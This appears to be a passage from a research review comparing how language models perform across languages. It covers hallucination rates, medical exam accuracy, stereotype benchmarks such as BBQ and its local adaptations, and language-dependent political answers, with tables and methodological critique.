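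For questions with free-form answers, Chen and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. They compared its grades with those of medical experts on 45 answers in each of three languages. In Thai the two nearly agreed, with averages of 3.85 and 3.84 out of 5. In Japanese the judge gave 3.93 and the experts 4.68. The judge therefore rated the Japanese and Thai answers about equally, while the experts rated the Japanese ones much higher. This shows that a judge can match experts in one language and grade lower than they do in another. It doesn't prove that the judge missed a real difference in quality between the two sets of answers, because different experts graded each language and some may have been stricter.

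### Detecting unsupported statements automatically

A multiple-choice score is a poor measure of the accuracy of the paragraphs a chatbot writes. Checking those paragraphs by hand in dozens of languages is expensive. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024), an early attempt to automate the checking, compared biographies that models wrote in 19 languages with Wikipedia. Error rates differed between languages, especially between high-resource and low-resource ones.

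*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) introduced a larger resource, MultiWikiQHalluA. It measures faithfulness, or whether an answer agrees with a text given to the model. If a Wikipedia article gives a bridge's opening year as 1931 and the model answers 1913, the answer is unfaithful. A faithful answer can still be factually wrong if the model repeats an error in the article.

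Thoresen and Smart started with articles, questions and correct answers from an existing collection. They asked GPT-5-mini to rewrite each correct answer with a plausible mistake, such as a different name, date or quantity, and to mark the words it had changed. Most of the mistakes were subtle. This produced 5,000 false answers in each of 215 languages. For 30 European languages, they trained classifiers, small models that label every token of an answer as supported or unsupported by the article. They used the classifiers to grade five models on 1,000 questions each in English, German, Danish and Icelandic. The table gives the share of answers with at least one token that the classifier flagged.

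| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic | Icelandic minus English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% | 53 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% | 24 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% | 24 points |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% | 17 points |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% | 16 points |

The two Qwen3 models offer the best comparison of model size because they belong to the same family. The larger one made fewer errors in every language, and the gap between Icelandic and English fell from 53 to 24 points. But the relative gap grew, as Icelandic answers were about 9 times as likely as English ones to contain a flagged token in the small model and about 13 times as likely in the large one. The English figures are small and rounded, but the ratio rises even after allowing for that.

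Most of the improvement came between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The classifier flagged 36% of Icelandic tokens for the smallest model, 17% for Qwen3-14B and still 15% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Thoresen and Smart caution that they tested too few models to separate the effect of size from those of design and training text.

The Icelandic figures may also be too high. Thoresen and Smart warn that their classifiers probably raise more false alarms in lower-resource languages, and that models split text in those languages into more tokens. The two problems compound each other. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of correct tokens, independently of one another, a correct 10-token answer has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% chance of at least one false alarm. If Icelandic needs 20 tokens for the same answer, the chance is 18.2%.

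In the tests used to choose the classifier, the winning design labelled about 90% of tokens correctly in Danish and German. But the errors in those tests were planted, like those in its training data. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) shows how much this can matter. Its detector was also trained on planted errors, and its German score was 89.5 out of 100 when checked against GPT-4's record of the errors it had planted, but 65.0 when checked against the judgement of human readers.

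ul Islam and colleagues therefore corrected their estimates for the detector's mistakes. Let P be the share of flagged tokens that really are wrong, and R the share of wrong tokens that the detector finds. The estimated number of wrong tokens is

flagged tokens × P ÷ R.

If a detector with 60% precision and 75% recall flags 100 tokens, the corrected estimate is 80. The researchers applied this correction to answers from six families of open-weight models, using about 51,000 questions in 30 languages. Smaller models again made more errors, and models that supported more languages also had higher error rates. After adjusting for answer length, the researchers found no clear relationship between the error rate and how much text a language has online.

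Both studies found that larger models make fewer errors, but their results for low-resource languages differ. Thoresen and Smart supplied an article, while ul Islam and colleagues asked models to answer from memory. Ul Islam and colleagues covered many more languages and corrected for detector error, but the correction relies on GPT-4's labels for 25 of their 30 languages. The differences are large enough that Icelandic answers probably contain more errors than English ones, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

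### Conversations in Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin

Das, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages*, tested six models on everyday conversations. They translated two English dialogue collections with GPT-3.5, checked the translations by hand and had the models continue the conversations. They concluded that the models hallucinated very little in Mandarin and much more in Hindi and Farsi, and attributed the difference to the amount of training text.

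The study used three automatic measures. ROUGE-L measures how much of the wording matches a reference reply. FactCC is a classifier for factual consistency. Natural language inference (NLI) estimates whether one text follows from another. A higher score is better on all three, but their results for GPT-4o conflict on DailyDialog, one of the collections.

| Measure | Hindi | Farsi | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
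| ROUGE-L | 2.04 | 3.04 | 0.02 |
| FactCC | 99.90 | 99.90 | 99.90 |
| NLI | 8.09 | 5.51 | 93.56 |

Mandarin comes last on ROUGE-L, ties on FactCC and is far ahead on NLI. The low ROUGE-L score may simply be due to the lack of spaces between Chinese words, which can make a program that counts matching words fail. The identical FactCC scores suggest that this classifier could hardly tell good replies from bad ones. Only NLI is left to support the main conclusion, and its results are inconsistent. On the same dialogues, GPT-3.5 scored 55.07 in Hindi and only 26.83 in Mandarin.

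Whether the newer model narrowed the gap also depends on the measure. On BlendedSkillTalk, the other collection, Mandarin's lead over Hindi grew from 38 points with GPT-3.5 to 59 with GPT-4o when measured by NLI, but shrank from 2 points to almost nothing when measured by FactCC. The other four models had about 1 to 8 billion parameters, but they differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of size.

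Many of the failures were also not factual errors. When a speaker in a Hindi dialogue asked "how old are your kids?", GPT-3.5 replied that it would be happy to help answer the question, which is a poor reply but not a false statement. The study gives some evidence that the models followed Hindi and Farsi conversations less well, but very little about how often they would state something false about an election or a disease.

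### Medical questions

HealMed covers medicine, a sensitive subject, and tests several models from 2026. It has 1,000 questions in each of nine languages, and 23 physicians and other medical experts worked on it over two years. Most of its machine translations came from GlobMed, a collection in 20 languages. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) introduced GlobMed and also found large disparities for low-resource languages.

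The table shows the percentage of correct answers on one part of HealMed, a set of multiple-choice exam questions called MedExpQA.

| Model | English | Japanese | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 89.3 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.3 | 92.0 | 93.3 | 92.0 | 85.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 86.7 | 92.0 | 86.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.3 | 90.7 | 89.3 | 86.7 | 81.3 |
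| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.3 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 50.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 85.3 | 85.3 | 84.0 | 76.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 69.3 | 54.7 | 64.0 | 26.7 | 1.3 |

The scores move in steps of 1.33 points, which corresponds to 75 questions, so small differences mean little. GPT-5.4 did equally well in English and Zulu, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 12 points lower in Zulu. The open-weight models in the table did far worse in Zulu. Qwen3-32B without reasoning got about one Zulu question right out of 75, far fewer than random guessing would. It probably often failed to follow the instruction to reply with a single letter, so a lack of medical knowledge doesn't fully explain its score.

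Chen and colleagues combined this set with three other multiple-choice sets and two that test whether one medical statement follows from another, then compared average accuracy in six higher-resource languages with accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The five proprietary models, which included the four leading ones in the table, had the highest accuracy and the smallest gaps, 1.9 to 5.5 points. Their developers don't publish their sizes, so the result can't be attributed to size.

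Among models of known size, size predicts the gap poorly. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B had almost the same overall accuracy, about 65%, but the gap was 26.8 points for Qwen, the larger model, and 9.7 points for Gemma. Three specialised models with extra medical training still had gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points. The loss of accuracy also varied widely among "low-resource" languages. Averaged over all 14 models, accuracy was 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, about the same loss as in Japanese and Chinese, but 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu.

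Ten of the models also wrote free-form answers to medical questions. The judge gave an overall score below 3 out of 5 to 10.3% of the answers in English, 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. Wrong or unnatural medical terms were the most common problem, and 22.5% of the Zulu answers scored low for safety. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did as well in the lower-resource languages as in the others, while all eight open-weight models did worse. But the experts had checked the judge only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, so its reliability is unknown in the two languages with the worst results.

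### The newest models

The studies of true and false statements, supplied articles and conversations mostly tested small models that are already old. The main evidence on the newest models comes from their developers. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives Global-MMLU results for four current models as a percentage of each model's English score. The rows run from the most capable model to the least.

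| Model | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

There is strong evidence that the gap between English and other languages on exam questions shrinks as models improve. In Yoruba, Haiku falls 13% short of its English score and Fable 1.5%. An October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* listed Claude Opus 4 at 78.9% of its English score in Yoruba and 89.5% in Swahili. That version used a different translation of the questions, but Opus 4's 21% shortfall in Yoruba is far larger than the translation effects in HealMed, so most of the improvement since then is probably real.

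Reporting scores as percentages of the English score can make a gap look smaller than it is for users. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly in English. A relative score of 98.5% in Yoruba then means that it answers 93.6% correctly, so wrong answers rise from 5.0 to 6.4 per 100, an increase of more than a quarter. Anthropic also ran the models at their highest reasoning setting and excluded questions that safety filters blocked or that went unanswered. The excluded questions made up at most 1.7% of the questions for any score, but that maximum is about as large as Fable's shortfall in Yoruba.

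Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average accuracy of 94.0% across the 42 languages of Global-MMLU, compared with 89.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. On MILU, which includes questions about Indian culture, Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0% and Sonnet 5 averaged 89.3%. Both tests are multiple-choice, so models can gain points by guessing. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, on factual questions without reference material. It declined to answer less often than its predecessor and gave more correct answers, but also more incorrect ones.

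A high score on a multilingual test doesn't guarantee a good command of the language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that results on popular multilingual benchmarks closely follow results on English tests of the same skill and often disagree with users' preferences. The models it tested reasoned mostly in English, whatever the language of the question. A model can choose the right multiple-choice answer in Yoruba this way and still explain it badly, although GPT-5.4's free-form medical answers suggest that some leading models can both choose and explain answers well.

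Exam questions are mostly encyclopaedic and have one short, settled answer, whereas voters need current local rules that include every required step. All four Claude models keep at least 98% of their English score on Global-MMLU when tested in Spanish. The equivalent figure is 77% for the six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested on US voter questions.

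## Tests of social stereotypes in several languages

Unlike factual questions, the question of how a model should describe old people or migrants has no agreed answer. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, avoids this problem by asking questions that nobody could answer from the information given. Its 58,492 multiple-choice questions in English cover nine subjects of prejudice, including age, disability, race and religion. Researchers have since produced versions in more than fifteen other languages.

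### How BBQ measures stereotypes

One BBQ question describes a grandfather and his grandson walking slowly home from the shops and asks who was struggling to walk. This context is ambiguous, so the correct choice is "unknown", and a model that picks the grandfather has probably relied on a stereotype. A longer version, called the disambiguated context, adds which of them was having a hard time and which walked ahead with the groceries. The facts fit the stereotype in half of such contexts and contradict it in the other half. If the text names the grandson and the model still picks the grandfather, it has followed the stereotype instead of the evidence.

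BBQ also asks the reverse question, such as who found the walk easy, because a model might answer "grandfather" whatever the question. The stereotyped answer to the reverse question is the grandson.

Liang and Mahmoud (2025), in *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, set out the scores that Parrish and colleagues devised. In disambiguated contexts the score is

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ answers other than "unknown") − 1.

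It runs from −1, when every such answer goes against the stereotype, to 1, when every one follows it. In ambiguous contexts, researchers multiply the result by (1 − accuracy), which brings the score closer to 0 the more often a model answers "unknown". The table shows two hypothetical models on 100 ambiguous questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" answers | 80 | 90 |
| Stereotyped answers | 15 | 9 |
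| Answers against the stereotype | 5 | 1 |
| Score before multiplying | 2 × 15/20 − 1 = 0.50 | 2 × 9/10 − 1 = 0.80 |
| Final score | 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 |

Model B has a lower score than Model A and gives fewer stereotyped answers. But 90% of its guesses follow the stereotype, compared with 75% of Model A's, so it could do more harm in a task that requires a choice, such as ranking two job applicants.

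The final score also equals the number of stereotyped answers minus the number against the stereotype, divided by the number of questions. For Model A this is (15 − 5)/100. Many later versions of BBQ use this simpler form, and the two differ only when a model gives an answer not among the options. Neither form shows how one-sided the errors are, so a report should also give the share of "unknown" answers.

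### What a translated test misses

Parrish and colleagues warned that a low BBQ score would not show that a model is unbiased in another culture. The clearest example is caste, which English tests never include, as Gamboa and colleagues noted in their review.

Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *BharatBBQ*, wrote 25 question templates on caste. One describes two people discussing their finances and asks which of them is business-minded. The only clue is their surnames, Agarwal and Sharma. Only Agarwal suggests the Baniya caste, which a common stereotype associates with trade. Tomar and colleagues also added templates on India's regions and removed some American ones. In a question about a grandfather, they replaced an American supermarket with an Indian chain.

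Translation can reverse the meaning of a bias score. *PBBQ* (Farsi, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reports that BBQ contains a stereotype that poor people value success in education more than rich people do, while the common belief in Iran may be the opposite. If a model repeated the Iranian belief, the translated test would count its answer as going against the stereotype and lower its bias score.

Grammar causes other difficulties. Finnish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so two English test sentences that differ only in the pronoun become identical. Individual words can also be a problem. In *BanglaBBQ*, Gomes, Rahman and colleagues (2026) report that in a trial for a Bangladeshi version, a model almost never chose the literal translation of "unknown". They replaced it with the Bangla for "not enough information", which the model chose about as often as it chose "unknown" in English. This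 made the test usable, but their comparison of accuracy in the two languages depends partly on this choice of wording.

Many adaptations of BBQ now follow a method developed for the Korean version, including the Filipino adaptation in *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026). Researchers keep a template if the stereotype exists locally, change the group if the stereotype is about a different one, remove the template if neither applies, and write new templates for local prejudices. Gomes and colleagues removed 20 of BBQ's 25 religion templates, many of which concerned groups rarely found in Bangladesh. They also removed a template linking beards with poverty, because a beard there can be a sign of religious faith.

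*LLM-jp* (2024), a report on a Japanese research collaboration, describes a test based more closely on the original BBQ. The researchers machine-translated BBQ, then changed and checked the result by hand. They kept five of the nine subjects and left out nationality, race, religion and socio-economic status. *JUBAKU* (2026) has since introduced a separate Japanese benchmark for culturally grounded stereotypes.

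Local people can help decide which stereotypes belong in a test. Ruiz-Fernández, Mina and colleagues collected 705 survey answers for *ESBBQ and CABBQ* (2025), their Spanish and Catalan versions. Farsi and colleagues asked 250 Persian speakers which of 307 stereotypes they had heard or believed. Gomes and colleagues had Bangladeshi students judge 466 new templates and kept 372. In English, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.475 on the kept templates and 0.179 on the rejected ones. This suggests the model had learned stereotypes that Bangladeshis recognise, although the rejected set was small and covered a different mix of subjects.

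Gamboa and colleagues found that 11% of the non-English benchmarks they reviewed took no account of culture. Another 52% involved local people but did not record which cultural problems they addressed. A low bias score on such a test could mean that the model is fair, or that the questions contain few prejudices that people in the country hold.

### The same stereotypes in different languages

A test with different stereotypes in each language cannot isolate the effect of language. In *MBBQ*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) therefore kept only stereotypes that native speakers recognised in all four languages tested: English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. This left 98 templates on six subjects, with no questions on race, religion or nationality. To check whether models could answer such questions, they also made a control version that replaced descriptions such as "the grandfather"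 and "the grandson" with first names. Two of the seven models performed too poorly to include in the comparison of bias.

When bias differed between languages, it was generally highest in Spanish and lowest in English or Turkish. In ambiguous contexts, a small model called Zephyr had bias scores of 0.085 in English, 0.123 in Dutch, 0.130 in Spanish and 0.040 in Turkish. The low Turkish score may reflect poor comprehension, since nearly all the models were least accurate in Turkish and a model that misunderstands a text may also fail to apply the stereotype. GPT-3.5, the most accurate model, showed no significant difference in bias between languages. All of these models are now old.

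BharatBBQ is much larger, with 49,108 questions in each of eight languages: English, Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Odia and Assamese. Tomar and colleagues tested five families of open-weight models and concluded that bias was higher in Indian languages than in English. In ambiguous contexts, for example, Google's Gemma had a bias score of 0.025 in English and 0.15 in Bengali.

Their evidence for this is stronger in disambiguated contexts, where the text settles the answer, than in ambiguous ones. In disambiguated contexts, their score compares correct answers that fit the stereotype with correct answers that contradict it, and nearly every model did worse on this score in Indian languages. In ambiguous contexts, the score only counts how often a model names the stereotyped group, whatever the question. Suppose a model always names that group when asked who stole something and always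 names the other group when asked who was honest. All its answers fit the stereotype, but it scores zero because it names both groups equally often.

Tomar and colleagues recognised this weakness and added a second measure, the share of ambiguous questions that receive a stereotyped answer. Some models did worse in English on this measure. But it is also flawed, because it does not subtract answers that go against the stereotype. A model that never answers "unknown" and picks one of the two people at random would score 0.5. Llama rarely chose "unknown" in English, which would raise its score even if it had no prejudice. So it remains unclear whether the models were more biased in Indian languages or in English on ambiguous questions.

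Gomes and colleagues used the standard formula and found that which language scored higher depended on the stereotypes tested. On the new templates about Bangladesh, Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0.293 in English and 0.210 in Bangla. On templates adapted from BBQ, it scored 0.106 in English and 0.178 in Bangla. A language gap measured on one set of stereotypes may therefore be a poor predictor of the gap on another.

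Scores also depend on how the instructions are worded. Across three versions of the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini's English score on the new templates ranged from 0.264 to 0.475. With the first version, the model was more biased in English than in Bangla by 0.076, but with the third it was more biased in Bangla. Researchers who use only one prompt can easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of language.

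### Do stronger models rely less on stereotypes?

The Spanish and Catalan versions give the clearest evidence that they may not. Each has 27,320 questions on ten subjects, including the regions of Spain. Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues tested 17 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, both before and after training to follow instructions. All the models favoured stereotyped answers on average, and bias generally rose with size. Among base models, the larger ones were often less accurate in ambiguous contexts. For example, the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM chose "unknown" less often than the 1.7-billion-parameter one and had a higher bias score.

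Training in the language did not protect against bias either. The most accurate instruction-tuned model in disambiguated contexts came from Salamandra, a family developed with an emphasis on Spanish and Catalan, but the same model had the highest bias score in ambiguous contexts. It may have learned Spanish prejudices along with the language. But its developers had not yet given it safety training, so its results are a poor guide to how finished products behave.

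Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues point out that the smallest models often failed even when the text contained the answer. These models' low bias scores may therefore reflect poor reading, which would explain part of the rise in bias scores with model size. The effect of size was also weaker after instruction tuning, and the larger instruction-tuned models were more accurate in both kinds of context.

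Farsi and colleagues summarise a similar result for the Japanese version, *JBBQ* (2024). Among eight models tested on 50,856 question pairs, those with more parameters tended to have higher bias scores. They also report that on the Basque version, larger models did better when the text settled the answer but were more biased when it did not. These summaries give no scores for individual models, so it is hard to tell how large the effects were or whether poor reading comprehension explains them too.

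The Persian results are harder to interpret. Farsi and colleagues put 37,742 questions on 16 subjects to eight models, including three that other developers had tuned for Persian. They write that the Persian models were generally more biased. Their table supports this only when the text settles the answer, where the Persian models had an average bias score of 0.073 and the other five 0.020. In ambiguous contexts the Persian models were less biased, with an average of 0.051 compared with 0.086. One of them, Maral, scored almost zero in these contexts, but its accuracy was little better than chance when the text contained the answer. The score for ambiguous contexts uses the probabilities a model assigns to each option, so it is not comparable with BBQ scores from other studies.

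The most recent study, by Gomes and colleagues, suggests the opposite about size. They tested four models in September and October 2026. The table gives results for ambiguous questions on the new Bangladeshi templates. The last column shows how one-sided the guesses were, calculated by dividing the bias score by the share of answers other than "unknown".

| Model | Language | "Unknown" answers | Bias score | Share of guesses that follow the stereotype |
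|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | English | 17% | 0.425 | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B | Bangla | 7% | 0.336 | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | English | 46% | 0.293 | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | Bangla | 55% | 0.210 | 74% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | English | 37% | 0.475 | 88% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Bangla | 38% | 0.399 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | English | 80% | 0.146 | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Bangla | 69% | 0.218 | 85% |

The larger Qwen3 model had a lower bias score than the smaller one in both languages but, as in the hypothetical example, only because it answered "unknown" more often. Its guesses were about as one-sided as the smaller model's in English and more one-sided in Bangla. Gemini had the lowest score in English, but when it guessed, it followed the stereotype about six times out of seven.

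These results may be consistent with the Spanish ones. Larger models seem to absorb more of the associations in their training text, while post-training teaches them to decline questions they cannot answer. The bias score then rises or falls depending on which effect is stronger. The gap between languages would close only if post-training worked in every language. Gemini's answers suggest it does not yet, since the model chose "unknown" for 80% of the English questions but only 69% of the Bangla ones.

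When the text contained the answer, each of the four models was correct on at least 96% of questions from the new templates. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini were almost always correct, even when the answer contradicted the stereotype. Their responses therefore showed prejudice almost only when the text lacked the necessary information. All four models date from 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 may score differently.

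### When two tests disagree about the same model

A model may pass BBQ because post-training has taught it to recognise such questions. Researchers therefore also use implicit tests, which look for associations without asking for a judgement about anyone. Bai and colleagues had adapted one of these, the Implicit Association Test from psychology, for language models, and Liang and Mahmoud used their version. The researchers gave GPT-4 two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words about weddings and offices, and told it to assign each word to one of the names. The score is

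(share of Julia's words that are about weddings) + (share of Ben's words that are about offices) − 1.

If Julia gets all the wedding words and Ben all the office words, the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If each gets half of each set, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.

Liang and Mahmoud ran this test and BBQ in English, Chinese, Arabic, French and Spanish. Age was the least biased subject on BBQ, where the scores for Chinese and Arabic in ambiguous contexts were slightly negative, at −0.02 and −0.10. But it was the most biased subject on the word test, with a score above 0.75 in every language and almost 1 in Arabic. English also looked much better on BBQ than on the word test, so the choice of test affected comparisons between languages as well as between subjects.

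The disagreement arises partly because BBQ, unlike the word test, lets a model answer "unknown". In the word test, GPT-4 had to assign every word to a group, even if it would never describe a real old person that way. The high scores show an association, but not how often it would affect an answer to a user. Liang and Mahmoud call BBQ an explicit test, while Neplenbroek and colleagues say it measures implicit stereotypes because the questions never state the prejudice outright.

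The study's BBQ scores also need caution, because the researchers used a machine translation and only the first 100 questions on each subject. On nationality questions where the text settled the answer, they report accuracy above 90% in every language but bias scores of 0.50 or more in most of them. Both results could not occur on a balanced set of questions. Half of the correct answers would go against the stereotype, so even if all the errors followed it, no more than 60% of the answers could be stereotyped, which gives a maximum score of 0.20. The first 100 questions were probably not balanced, in which case even a model that answered them correctly would have looked biased.

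Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, compared BBQ with writing stories in English and Korean, a task closer to ordinary use. In one example, a man and a woman both leave graduate school. One plans to marry and adopt children, and the other has a job offer from an uncle. The model has to continue the story without being told which person has which plan. If it makes the woman the one who wants a family, it has used a stereotype to fill in the missing information. GPT-4 read the finished stories and answered the BBQ questions about them. The researchers ran every story with the characters in both orders, to allow for models that simply follow the order in which the characters appear.

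All ten models produced more stereotyped stories than stories that went against the stereotype. Their BBQ scores were no guide to how biased their stories were. In English the two were unrelated, and in Korean, models with lower BBQ scores wrote slightly more biased stories. Within a family, the stronger models tended to do better on BBQ but worse on stories. OpenAI's models show the second half of this pattern:

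| Model | Bias in English stories | Bias in Korean stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.25 |

There were exceptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower than the weaker Claude 3 Haiku in English (0.10 vs. 0.16) but higher in Korean (0.24 vs. 0.17). Stronger models may also identify characters more clearly in their stories, which would give them more opportunities to follow a stereotype.

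The difference between GPT-4o's English and Korean scores reflects more than language, because the Korean stories came from the Korean version of BBQ and cover some different prejudices. But GPT-3.5 Turbo scored almost the same on both sets of stories. OpenAI's newer models showed more bias in both languages on this task, and the increase was about three times as large in Korean.

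## Political questions put to the same model in different languages

Swiss citizens vote on federal proposals several times a year, and before each vote the government publishes a booklet explaining them in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Researchers can use these booklets to test whether language alone changes a model's political answers, because every version describes the same proposals to people who live under the same law.

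### One ballot, four languages

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked nine companies' flagship models about 48 federal votes held between March 2021 and March 2026. Barmettler gave each model the booklet's short summary and required it to reply with only Yes or No. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer 98% of the German questions, so Barmettler left it out of the main comparison.

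| Model | Same answer in every language | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77.1% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
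| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

GPT-5.4's answer depended on the language in only one of the 48 votes. Mistral was the least consistent model, at 50.0%, and even that figure is too high. Mistral declined 42% of the Romansh questions, or about 20 of 48, and Barmettler dropped refused answers before checking whether the rest agreed. On those 20 votes, Mistral counted as consistent if its answers matched in just three languages. The other columns show that Mistral answered Yes to 8 votes in German and No to only about 5 in Romansh, so it gave the same answer in all four languages on at most 13 votes, or 27%.

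The refusals also inflate Mistral's 82% Yes rate in Romansh, which comes from about 28 answers. If every refusal counted as a No, the rate would be 48%, still far above the 17% in German.

These swings seem to come from a tendency in both models to answer Yes or No that varies with the language, rather than from a shift to the left or right. In German, Mistral rejected 78% of the progressive proposals and 88% of the conservative ones. In Italian, Llama answered Yes to 94% of all proposals. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in an older Llama model, which called most Korean statements true. The differences between the models' German and French answers also did not follow the differences between German-speaking and French-speaking cantons, although 48 votes are too few to rule out a modest link.

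Language also affected whether a model answered at all. With the short summary, Gemini refused 98% of the questions in German but 54% in Romansh. Adding the full arguments for and against cut its refusals to 13%. Grok refused more often when it received longer texts, including at least half of the questions in French. The good reasons for a chatbot not to tell people how to vote apply equally in German and Romansh.

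### Writing about China and the United States

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, tested writing requests because people often ask chatbots for help with writing and rarely for a one-word vote. They used about 13,400 news articles to draw up 30 issues about China from American coverage and 30 about the United States from Chinese coverage. They combined each issue with 100 ordinary requests, such as a letter to a boss or the plot of a novel, in three framings and in both English and Chinese. This gave 36,000 prompts for each of four models.

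Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the replies as favourable, neutral or critical towards the issue, after the researchers had checked its labels against human ones. Between 43% and 67% of replies were neutral. The table shows the percentage of favourable replies minus the percentage of critical ones.

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
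|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen-3 (China) | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

Switching from English to Chinese made every model 17 to 43 percentage points more favourable on China-related issues. Three of the four went from mostly critical to mostly favourable. Language mattered less on US-related issues, and its effect depended on where the model came from. In Chinese, the American models became slightly more favourable and the Chinese models became more critical.

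Lim and Röttger used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how much replies varied with the language of the question and with the model's country of origin. The measure is zero when two sets of replies have the same mix of labels and rises as the mixes grow more different. It averaged 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between American and Chinese models. Language had the larger effect on many China-related issues, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, while origin had the larger effect on most US-related ones, such as American influence in Latin America.

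The scores for US issues are harder to interpret, because a reply favourable to the issue was not always favourable to the United States. One of the 30 issues was China's publication of a report on human rights in the United States, and another was closer cooperation between China and Russia against the United States. The comparison by origin is also limited to two models from each country, which differ in many ways besides their makers' nationality.

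Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, found a related pattern in models' opinions of world leaders. They adapted 39 questions from opinion polls, such as whether a leader can get things done, and asked eight models in English and Mandarin about the leaders of 197 countries. They scored the answers from −1 (unfavourable) to 1 (favourable).

All eight models rated democratic leaders higher on average than authoritarian ones in both languages, but for six of them the difference was smaller in Mandarin. It fell from 0.18 to 0.05 for DeepSeek V3 and from 0.15 to 0.10 for GPT-4o. It grew slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3.

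Part of the change was a general rise in approval. All eight models rated authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin, but six also rated democratic leaders higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from −0.09 to 0.09 for authoritarian leaders and from 0.05 to 0.20 for democratic ones. In Lim and Röttger's tests, every model also gave wholly favourable replies more often in Chinese, even on US-related issues. A uniform rise cannot be the whole explanation, however, because it would not narrow the difference between the two groups of leaders.

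In another test, which didn't use ratings, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked the models to name role models from 222 nationalities. On average, an LLM judge classified 35.9% of the political figures named in English as authoritarian, compared with 42.0% of those named in Mandarin.

### Two sides of a dispute

If a model draws more heavily on text in the language of the question, its answers about an international dispute might favour the country where that language is spoken. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, found such a tendency. They took seven questions about conflicts between countries with different languages, translated three wordings of each into both languages, and used the majority answer in each language. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, supported Greece's claim in the Aegean when asked in Greek and Türkiye's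 when asked in Turkish.

Models reversed their stance between languages in only 36.7% of cases, or 18 of the 49 combinations of seven models and seven questions. Some of those reversals may be due to chance. The researchers used a setting that makes answers vary, and every model they tested changed its stance on at least one issue when they just reworded the English question.

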